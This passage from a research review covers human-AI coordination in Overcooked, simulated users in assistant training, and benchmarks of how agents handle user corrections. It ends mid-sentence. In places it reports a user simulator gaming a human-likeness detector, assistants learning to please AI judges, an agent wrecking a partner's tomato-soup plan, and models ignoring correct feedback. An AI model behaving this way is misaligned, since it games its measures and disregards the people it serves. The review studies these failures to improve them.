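Agents trained through self-play tend to see the same few situations over and over, and an unfamiliar partner soon creates new ones. An agent that keeps walking into its partner may look stubborn when it is actually in a situation it doesn't recognize. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters in the simplest kitchen, some agents stood in a corner and others repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up again, although they had learned every step needed to make more soup.

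To test this explanation, Gessler and colleagues started practice games from situations that arise when unfamiliar agents meet. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the average score with an unfamiliar agent rose from 96 to 198. In a kitchen called Counter Circuit, where cooks do best by passing onions over a central counter, it rose from 59 to 140. The gap between playing with a copy and playing with an unfamiliar agent shrank by 40% in the ring-shaped kitchen, 58% in Counter Circuit, and 87% in the kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone.

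Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the failures in Overcooked. That seems too strong for the ring-shaped kitchen, where a gap of 71 points remained. All the partners in this test were also other agents. Still, the results show that an agent can play much better with unfamiliar partners without learning anything about them. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely.

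### The partner who wanted tomato soup

By 2021 researchers had a popular alternative to self-play that, like self-play, needed no recordings of people. In fictitious co-play, the method of *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), researchers train a pool of self-play agents and save copies from different stages of training. A new agent then trains with the whole pool, so it plays with partners of different habits and skill levels.

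All the partners in such a pool still want the same thing. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, showed why this is a problem using a kitchen where cooks could make onion soup or tomato soup. The tomatoes were further away, so making onion soup scored points faster, and every agent in the pool learned to make only onion soup. The agent trained with this pool had therefore never practised with a partner who wanted tomatoes. When its partner put tomatoes in a pot, it added onions, and the mixed soup scored nothing.

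This is the closest any experiment with these games comes to showing an assistant override a user with a different goal. The user's plan is sensible and would earn points, and the agent ruins it while pursuing what its training partners wanted. This looks more like ignoring the user than overriding them, though, because nothing indicates that the agent treated the tomatoes as a sign of what the user wanted. It may also have played badly because a pot with tomatoes in it was unfamiliar too, but under either explanation this is a case of misspecification.

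Yu and colleagues addressed this by giving the training partners different goals. They assigned random values to events in the game, so that one partner might gain 20 points for picking up a tomato and lose 5 for picking up an onion. They trained 36 partners this way, kept the 18 that behaved most differently from one another, and added 18 ordinary ones. They then trained the new agent with this mixed pool.

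The new agent then played with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. It averaged 278 points, compared with between 16 and 23 for three agents trained with ordinary pools of partners.

The new agent still learned from the game's score, along with bonuses for useful steps. Its reward did not depend on whether its partner got the soup they wanted. With a partner who insists on tomatoes, helping to make tomato soup is the best way left to score. If a partner wanted to keep one pot empty, or to cook slowly and talk, training would not reward the agent for going along unless doing so raised the score.

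Sixty volunteers also played with the agents, 12 in each of five kitchens. When Yu and colleagues asked them to score as high as they could, the new agent had no advantage in the tomato kitchen. In one of the two starting positions, it averaged 332 points, against 327 to 351 for the other agents. This isn't surprising, since onion soup was the better choice for a high score and people could adapt to a partner that made only onion soup.

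The ordinary agents put a wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes about 0.4 times per game and never added a tomato to it. The new agent made 0.21 wrong additions per game and 1.41 correct ones. It also did as well as the others with people who preferred onions, so learning to help with tomatoes did little or no harm to its play with them. Before the scored games, volunteers played with the agents for as long as they liked and ranked them. They clearly preferred the new agent in every kitchen except the ring-shaped one, where one of the ordinary agents ranked higher.

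### Generated partners and unfamiliar kitchens

A pool of 36 partners covers only a few of the ways people might play. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed pool with a model that generates partners. They trained it to compress a player's recorded moves into a few numbers that describe a style, and to reproduce play in that style. By picking new numbers for each practice game, they could produce an unlimited number of partners, including blends of styles that no recorded player had used. They could also use a few dozen recordings of people to steer the model towards human styles.

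Eighty people played one-minute games with the resulting agents. Some played in Counter Circuit and some in a variant that also offered tomato soup. The average team scores were:

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Variant with tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| Pool from fictitious co-play | 26 | 34 |
| Pool with a bonus for variety | 76 | 64 |
| Imitation of human play, as in Carroll and colleagues | 54 | 85 |
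| Generator trained on the varied pool | 81 | 88 |
| The same generator, steered by human recordings | 91 | 93 |

The human recordings mattered most where people had a choice of soup. There, the simple imitation method from 2019 beat both pools, and the best generator's lead over it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). A generator also can't supply goals missing from its training data. Liang and colleagues tried a generator trained on another pool, whose agents had never learned to use tomatoes, and it raised the score only from 27 to 35.

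One participant who played with the agent trained on imitated humans complained that it "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". Another noticed that an agent trained with generated partners had started leaving onions on the counter to save time, as the participant had.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner, as Carroll and colleagues had suggested six years earlier. The agent practised only with a copy of itself, but in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens, where memorised routes are useless. It then played with people in two kitchens it had never seen. It outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those kitchens, but scored lower than agents trained there with E3T, a method that uses a practice partner whose moves are partly random.

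People nonetheless rated the agent from the varied kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than the E3T agent, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues point out that adapting to someone who plays badly can lower the score. Some of the agent's apparent weakness in the scores may therefore come from letting the person lead. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) instead proposes an agent that steers its human teammates.

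No single figure shows how much of the gap with people this work has closed, because scores from different studies aren't comparable. In Counter Circuit, agents trained with fictitious co-play averaged 118 to 128 points with people in Yu and colleagues' study, which slowed the agents to human speed, and 26 points in Liang's one-minute games. Within Liang's study, the best agent scored about three and a half times as much as the weakest in Counter Circuit, but that ratio doesn't show how far either agent is from an ideal partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found, with 40 participants, that agents still generally score less with people than with other agents, and attributes the shortfall to differences in how experienced the players were.

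Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied partners with varied kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, published in November. They trained six partners across generated kitchens and saved a version of each at an early, middle and late stage of training. Their agent practised with all of these versions while learning to predict the state of the game after the next move, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. Seventy-three people each played one game with this agent and one with each of five other agents. The new agent had the highest average score, and people rated it as more adaptive and less often in their way. The study didn't include pairs of humans, so it can't show how much of the gap between AI and human partners remains.

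Zhang and colleagues could also read an estimate of a partner's skill from the agent's internal activity. For human partners, this estimate loosely matched their self-reported experience. With skilled AI partners, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and left the rest to them. With weak ones, it went to a fuller pot to make sure at least one soup got cooked. This resembles an estimate of β, how reliably someone plays, more than an estimate of what they want. The researchers acknowledge that the agent's internal activity reflects broad skill rather than a particular partner's intentions. Both kitchens in the human test offered only onion soup, so the test couldn't show how the agent would treat a partner who preferred tomatoes.

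## Experiments with simulated users and real people

Unlike a partner in Overcooked, someone chatting with an assistant can say what they want and complain if the answer is wrong. An assistant that trains with a simulated user can therefore practise taking corrections, as long as the simulated user corrects it as people would. Researchers have compared simulated users with real ones, and in one experiment they trained the same assistant with several simulated users and had people judge the results.

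### Polite, thorough and easily led

Naous and colleagues built UserLM-8b as an alternative to assistant models that role-play the user. They trained a language model that hadn't been trained as an assistant on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between ChatGPT and its users. The model received a short summary of what the user wanted and learned to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

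Two tests measured how firmly different simulated users stuck to their goals. In the first, the user asked a question, such as who sang a certain song, and the assistant said it didn't know and suggested another topic. GPT-4o, playing the user, kept pursuing its question 71% of the time, and UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time. In the second, the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on both tests, so a more capable assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user.

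Naous and colleagues suspect that models playing the user are so easily diverted because they are sycophantic, having been trained to please whoever they are talking to. If so, preference training affects both sides of a simulated conversation, and when an assistant drifts away from a request, the simulated user will often go along with it.

As the assistant on maths and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o simulating the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8b in that role. Part of this drop may be due to realistic variation in user behaviour, as UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more and often added its own demands, such as forbidding certain built-in functions. But UserLM-8b also passed on only about 76% of the information in its brief, against 85% for GPT-4o, so the assistant had less information to work with. The test included no real users, so it can't show which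 score is closer to what they would get.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench. In this test, an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. The agent can look up and change records, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer, but in this study people also played the same customers from the same written briefs. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users.

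Most of the general-purpose models were easier customers than people were. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The human typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when asked, so the exchange took eight turns. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, while people were polite in 15% of theirs.

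Real and simulated customers also reacted differently when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The human said so, later refused the proposed changes, and twice repeated that it was the wrong reservation. When GPT-4o played the customer in the same task and faced a similar mix-up, it apologised for not knowing which booking it meant, then told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip. An agent that trained with this simulated customer would get little practice handling objections. However, Zhou and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and their counts of angry or accusing language cover all messages, not only those that followed a mistake.

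When the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, its overall score for likeness to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the model now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and showed even less emotion than before.

Simulated users trained on human conversation did no better on this test. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models, including UserLM-8b, than with people. UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for likeness to people, while the best role-playing model scored 76.0 and separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. UserLM-8b sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the models'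 difficulty in following a complicated brief. An assistant's poor score with a simulated user, including the 57.4%, is therefore not evidence that the simulated user is realistic.

### Which people the simulated user resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether a simulated user represents some groups of people better than others. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria worked with a GPT-4o agent on shopping tasks from τ-bench. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each one five times with GPT-4o as the simulated customer and picked three at each level of success, from zero successes to five. The agent's average success rate with the simulated customer on these 18 tasks was therefore 50%.

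With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The averages are close, but the differences are larger when tasks are grouped by how often the agent succeeded with the simulated customer. On tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Chance probably explains some of the first difference, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth attempt, but chance can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%.

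The researchers compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The calibration error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success with people and its success with the simulated customer at the same difficulty.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
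|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 participants. Differences between countries were not significant. Because the researchers selected for race and dialect together, they couldn't isolate the effect of dialect. Still, a developer who tested this agent only with the simulated customer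 would miss a gap of 11 percentage points between two groups of customers.

A task can fail because of the customer's mistakes as well as the agent's. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault in each. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone in 49% of cases and the customer alone in 40%. With people, they blamed the agent in about 24% and the customer in 62%, because people misunderstood their briefs or carried out only part of them. Someone returning their own air purifier would be less likely to forget what they wanted. Experiments in which people act from a script may therefore exaggerate how often real customers fail to get help, even though they capture how people write.

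Simulated users have also made assistants look better than they are at giving medical advice. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Chatbots given the scenarios directly usually named a relevant condition. But people who consulted the same chatbots did no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked, partly because they often left out details the chatbot needed. Simulated patients did better than the real participants.

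### Training the same assistant with different users

The studies described so far tested assistants that were already trained. Suh and colleagues measured how the simulated user affects the assistant that trains with it. They trained four copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used the same training method and AI judges for each copy and changed only the simulated user. This is similar to retraining an Overcooked agent with a new partner.

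All four simulated users came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

- The *simple role-player* received a goal and instructions on how to act like a user, and wrote every message itself, including the first.
- The *role-player with a real opening* had the same instructions, but each conversation started with a message that a WildChat user had actually sent.
- The *role-player with personas* also started from a real message, and was sometimes told to be impatient, make typing errors or ask side questions.
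- The *fitted simulator* started from a real message too, but the researchers had trained it to predict what WildChat users wrote, much as Naous and colleagues trained UserLM-8b.

The researchers took the simple role-player's instructions from earlier work. It was told to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and mention preferences such as "I prefer short answers". The impatient persona was told to respond to wordy answers with complaints like "too long" or "just answer". These instructions were a good start, but instructions alone are not enough to make a model behave like a real user.

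Each training run involved roughly 100,000 simulated conversations. The researchers then recruited 283 people online to compare the original assistant, the one trained with the simple role-player and the one trained with the fitted simulator. Each participant chose a writing task, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it so that they had something definite in mind. They then held a conversation of at least five turns with two of the assistants. At every turn they saw both replies side by side without knowing which assistant wrote which, picked the one they preferred and explained why. The conversation continued from that reply.

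The assistant trained with the simple role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the original assistant, counting each tie as half a win. The 95% confidence interval ran from 46.5% to 54.9%, so the training brought no measurable gain. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-player, and both intervals were above 50%.

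The study found no clear evidence that role-play training made the assistant worse, though the interval includes both a small loss and a modest gain. The result is still awkward for developers because the training greatly improved its own measure of success. The AI judges' average score for conversations with the simple role-player rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

### When the assistants swap users

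To test whether these gains depended on the training partner, Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulated user. They included a second fitted simulator that had not been used to train any of the assistants. This simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. The table gives the judges' average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Each column is an assistant, and each row is the simulated user it talked to during testing.

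| Tested with | Original assistant | Trained with simple role-player | Trained with real opening | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
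| Second fitted simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to serve than others. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored highest in every row, even with role-players it had not been trained with. The assistant trained with the simple role-player almost matched it when both talked to the simple role-player, but scored nearly 10 points lower when they talked to either fitted simulator. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulated user it was trained with, as earlier work had generally done, would see little difference between the best and worst of the trained assistants.

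Suh and colleagues also compared the assistant trained with the fitted simulator to the one trained with the role-player given real openings, turn by turn. When the user was that role-player, the gap between the assistants stayed roughly the same throughout the conversation. When the user was the fitted simulator, both assistants scored lower in later turns, but the gap grew because the role-play-trained one fell faster. This is probably because each unfamiliar reply leads the assistant further from the conversations it practised, as happened to the self-play cooks. In the study with people, the better assistant's lead also tended to grow over the five turns, but there were too few comparisons per turn to be sure.

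Training with a larger fitted simulator produced better assistants, but training with a larger persona role-player did not. The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which an assistant writes the next reply and AI judges check it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with the original persona role-player met 57.7% of the requirements. Replacing the model behind the role-player with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 57.5% and 59.2%, and the differences were not significant. Fitted simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8%. The researchers suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, whereas a larger fitted model learns human habits more accurately.

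### Where the gain came from

The people in the study compared only the simplest role-player with the fitted simulator, and those two differ in more than one way. The role-player, for example, invents its opening message instead of starting from a real one. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the simple role-player met 53.6% of requirements. Adding real opening messages raised that to 56.6%, adding personas to 57.7%, and switching to the fitted simulator to 61.5%. Roughly 3 points of the 7.9-point gain therefore came with the real opening messages, 1 with the personas and 4 with the more realistic replies.

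Participants in the human study never tried the assistant trained with personas, so the result doesn't show that all role-play training is useless. On WildBench, that assistant beat the original in 61.3% of comparisons, compared with 55.4% for the simplest version and 68.4% for the fitted one. People might well have preferred it to the original too.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user. It wrote single replies at various points in real WildChat conversations, and the same judges scored them. On WildBench it met 61.0% of requirements, almost the same as the assistant trained with the fitted simulator. WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies in real conversations. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher. These results suggest that exposure to real users'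 messages helps, and that a realistic simulator is one way to provide it. Another option is to train on real users' replies to the assistant itself.

Some of the gain from training with the simple role-player probably reflects preferences of the AI judges that people don't share. When the fitted simulator played the user, the judges still gave the assistant trained with the role-player 72.9 points, 12 more than the original, but people saw no difference between those two assistants. If unrealistic users were the only fault in the training, most of the 12-point gain should have disappeared when a more realistic simulator played the user. The comparison isn't conclusive because the people only did writing tasks. But the same two judge models had scored the assistants during training, and an assistant can learn to produce what a judge scores highly, just as it can learn to suit a simulated user.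 On WildBench, where three other AI models did the judging, the role-play-trained assistant's advantage was small.

Zhou and colleagues' research on τ-bench gives another reason for caution about AI judges. They asked GPT-5.1 to rate conversations that people had taken part in and then rated. Its ratings were considerably higher than the participants' for how human-like the agent was, higher for willingness to use it again, and slightly lower for whether the task had been completed. The benchmark's automatic check also agreed poorly with participants, who rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures. Some participants may have been wrong, because a customer can't see the shop's database, but others had accepted a solution that the check didn't recognise.

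### Longer answers from better training

According to Suh and colleagues, participants often found the assistant trained with the fitted simulator more personal and more attentive to the conversation, but it tended to lose when they wanted brevity or a strict format. Some called its writing too long or too literary. The original assistant was more direct, and one participant preferred it to the role-play-trained version because its answers were "straight to the point, which is better for a short blog post". Another participant preferred the role-play-trained version because they had wanted a longer letter.

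Results on WildBench were similar. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator improved most over the original in neutrality and cultural sensitivity, specific detail, and clarity. There was no significant change in how well it followed instructions about length and format.

The scoring may explain this. The judges knew each simulated user's goal, so they could penalise a long answer to someone who wanted a short one. But their instructions reserved the top score for answers with "thorough and accurate information" and didn't mention length. Changing the simulated user changed the messages the assistant had to answer, but not the standard for a good answer. The fitted simulator could produce complaints about long replies, but these would affect training only if they changed the judges' scores. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with judges who rewarded brevity,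 or with users who scored the replies themselves.

The design of the human study also limits what we can learn from it about how users correct an assistant. At each turn, participants chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the one they preferred. If one assistant ignored a request for a shorter draft and the other followed it, the participant could pick the second without mentioning the problem. Someone with a single assistant would have to ask again. The study measured which assistant people preferred, not how often either one ignored an instruction, overrode one or concealed that it had done so.

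Writing tasks probably also favoured the fitted simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the simple role-player was 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that the quality of a story depends more on what the user wants than the quality of a maths answer does, since the latter depends mostly on whether the assistant can solve the problem. They limited the human study to writing because people who could ask about anything might have entered private information, and few members of the public could have done a specialised task such as programming.

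It is also uncertain whether the results hold for larger assistants. The assistant had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind the leading commercial products. When the researchers repeated the WildBench experiment with a model half the size, the assistants ranked in the same order, and the one trained with the fitted simulator won 67.0% of comparisons with its starting model. This makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't test a larger model. A large assistant may already cope with untidy messages and so have less to gain. It may also be better at finding and exploiting a simulator's weaknesses, which would make a realistic simulator more important. All the conversations were in English.

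Even with these limits, the experiment is the most direct evidence that the idealised user in training affects how well a chat assistant serves people. The assistants had the same starting point, judges and training method, but one was trained with a simulated user that wrote like real users, and people preferred it. The effect was moderate, as that assistant would win about 57 of 100 comparisons with the role-play-trained one.

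### Building a more convincing user

Since then, researchers have tried to make simulated users that both write like people and keep to their goals. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, found that existing models usually do only one of these. GPT-5.6 Sol conveyed its goals well, but only about 10% of its conversations passed as human on at least one of three automatic detectors. Fitted simulators sounded more natural but often strayed from their goals or stopped before explaining what they wanted.

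Gul and colleagues' own model, UserLM-2.0, starts as a fitted simulator and is then trained further. An AI judge rewards it for conveying its goal, and a detector rewards it for messages that look human. With a fixed detector, the simulator soon learned to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, so the researchers regularly retrained the detector on the simulator's latest output.

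A conversation counted as valid if the simulated user conveyed at least 80% of its goal, ended the conversation, avoided basic errors such as switching roles, and passed as human with at least one detector. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time. The strongest earlier simulator, at 14.1%, was the fitted one from Suh's experiment, which had produced the best assistant there. Its task was easier in training because each conversation started from a real message that probably conveyed much of the goal. But the result also suggests that a simulated user can be useful for training long before it can convincingly replace a person.

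In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) tried to do without separate judges by training simulated users to write down a private reaction and a rating from 1 to 5 before each reply. The private reaction matters because a user who thinks an answer is poor may rephrase the question instead of complaining. An assistant trained on these ratings did about as well as one trained with external AI judges, and the training took less than half the computing power. Their fitted simulators also produced better assistants than role-playing ones did, in line with Suh's results, although this comparison used an automatic benchmark instead of people.

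In the same work, however, larger role-playing models were better at matching when real users complained. On a scale where 100 means that simulated users complained at exactly the same points in a conversation as real ones, role-playing versions of Google's Gemma model scored 57 with 4 billion parameters, 67 with 12 billion and 72 with 27 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, scored 79 by role-play alone, higher than any of the fitted simulators. Gemini may have had an unfair advantage, since it had also labelled which real messages were complaints and judged the simulated ones. Still, a strong model may predict fairly well when a user would object, even if it doesn't phrase the objection as a person would.

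*MIMESIS* (2026) extends the comparison to agents that carry out tasks. Its simulated user has 9 billion parameters and was trained on human conversations, with extra training on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it in eight environments outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, when tested with each of the nine simulated users that neither group had trained with. However, those nine were also language models. Suh's role-play-trained assistant had also improved with every simulated user in the table, including the two fitted ones, but people couldn't tell that it was any better.

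## Scripted tests of corrections and changes of mind

When a simulated user improvises, researchers can't always be sure what the assistant should have done next. Scripting the user's side avoids this problem. If the scripted user orders a chicken and then changes the order to a duck, an agent that buys a chicken has failed, and a program can check this without a judge. But a scripted user doesn't react. It won't rephrase a correction that didn't work or lose patience, as programmers do in real coding sessions, and it makes only the corrections that somebody thought to write.

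### Changing a request partway

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, built a test of this kind called InterruptBench. It has 165 tasks that an AI agent carries out by clicking and typing on copies of websites, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 altered the original request in three ways and wrote a message to put each one right:

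- In an *addition*, the user leaves out a detail and supplies it later.
- In a *revision*, the user gives a wrong detail and corrects it.
- In a *retraction*, the user sets an extra condition and then drops it.

The corrected request always means the same as the original, so the task's automatic checks still work. The researchers reviewed all the messages by hand.

The agent first works on the altered request from start to finish. The researchers then replay the first 60% of that run, insert the user's message and let the agent continue, with everything it has typed or clicked still in place. The uninterrupted run, in which the agent never receives the message, serves as the baseline. The researchers score it against the final request to measure how often an agent that ignored the message would succeed anyway.

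The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without the update and then with it.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

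All six models incorporated many of the updates. The gain is clearest for revisions, where an agent that keeps using the wrong detail almost never succeeds. Retractions brought the smallest gains because the baseline was already fairly high. Zou and colleagues meant every update to be necessary for the right answer, but Opus got 50 of the 165 retraction tasks right without the update, so many of the retracted conditions can't have mattered much.

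The researchers also measured how quickly agents adapted, using a success curve:

SR(k) = share of tasks completed within k actions of the interruption

The curves rise steeply until about the tenth action and then flatten. With additions, Opus had completed about 50% of tasks after ten actions and 55% after thirty. Agents that used the update therefore usually did so quickly, and extra time rarely helped the others.

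In one failed run, the user asked the agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong trip. Zou and colleagues note that an agent failing this way may even acknowledge the message. In this run, the agent didn't carry the change through to the page, and nothing suggests that it preferred the old starting point, although the failure would look like an override.

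Updates also sometimes hurt performance. Across all models and types of change, about one in five of the tasks that succeeded without the update failed with it. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, since an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time even when nothing has changed.

The main weakness of InterruptBench is that no agent received the complete request at the start. Opus failed 45% of the addition tasks, but it might have failed many of them even with a complete request. A further experiment gives a rough idea of how repeated corrections affect an agent's performance. The researchers altered each request in three ways at once and had the user correct the alterations in three separate messages. Opus then completed 42% of tasks, down from 52–55% when a single message was enough, but Sonnet and Haiku did about as well as before. All six models date from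 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so these success rates are out of date.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) took 600 tasks, such as writing a short program, querying a database or solving a school maths problem, and split each request into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message, and could reword or reorder the pieces but not change their content. In other runs, the model had the full request from the start.

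In one problem, a boy called Jay is making snowballs for a fight. The user first asks how long he will take to get ready, then mentions in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, and will then have to change its answer to the correct one, five hours.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the request came in pieces than when it came all at once. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries. Scores fell even though the models could try again after a wrong answer until the user ran out of pieces.

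Laban and Hayashi tested several possible explanations for the drop in scores. Models that received all the pieces in a single message still reached about 95% of their original score, so the splitting lost little information. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even with a request split in two, so small pieces weren't the cause. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, lost about as much as the others. Making the models' output less random barely helped.

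What changed most was consistency. A model's best runs were only 16% worse than with the full request, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. In other words, the models could often still do the task, but whether they did depended on how the conversation happened to go. The researchers trace this to four habits:

- The models attempted a full answer too early and filled the gaps with assumptions.
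- They relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts, and their answers became bloated as they patched them.
- They gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between.
- They wrote long replies, which contained more assumptions that they could later mistake for the user's requirements.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the task but don't understand what the user intends. The two accounts are compatible, because an assistant that guesses Jay's requirements too soon has misunderstood what Jay was still going to say.

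Preference training could encourage these habits. InstructGPT's raters skipped very unclear requests, and raters generally tend to favour full answers, so an assistant may learn to give a complete reply at once. But Laban and Hayashi compared finished assistants, not the same model before and after preference training, so their experiment can't confirm this.

Repeating the user's earlier messages helped somewhat. GPT-4o scored 93% when it got the complete request at the start, but averaged 59% when the request came in pieces. Its average rose to 65% when the user repeated everything so far in each message, and to 77% when the user repeated it all once at the end. That is still 16 points below its score with the complete request, which suggests that its own earlier answers continued to mislead it. Repeating everything only at the end also isn't practical, because nobody knows in advance which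 message will be the last.

### Correct feedback that doesn't get used

Jay's user never tells the assistant that its answer is wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a reliable source does. A model attempted a question, and if it was wrong, a second model explained the mistake. The second model could see the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter removed the final answer from its explanation so that the first model couldn't copy it. This continued for up to ten rounds, and the first model could see all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

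The five models were three versions of Meta's Llama and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. They answered nine sets of questions in areas such as mathematics, science and general knowledge. Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, which the researchers define as the accuracy of a model that made full use of the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below the target on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and 3 to 8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

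Good feedback still made a large difference. On AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed explanations, 26.7 percentage points more than when told only that its answer was wrong. The models therefore did take correction, but only partly.

The clearest sign of stubbornness came from the multiple-choice questions. With four options, anyone told each time that their choice was wrong can find the right one by the fourth attempt. But the models often kept choosing the same one or two options.

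Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the questions that the two versions of Claude still had wrong after ten rounds. It labeled between 63% and 100% of these failures, depending on the version and the set of questions, as "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude didn't use it properly. This label covers both models that disregard an explanation and models that can't follow it. In one task the models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar rules, and none got above 20% after ten rounds. A model that can't do this calculation will keep getting it wrong even if it takes the feedback into account.

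The researchers then looked for a cause:

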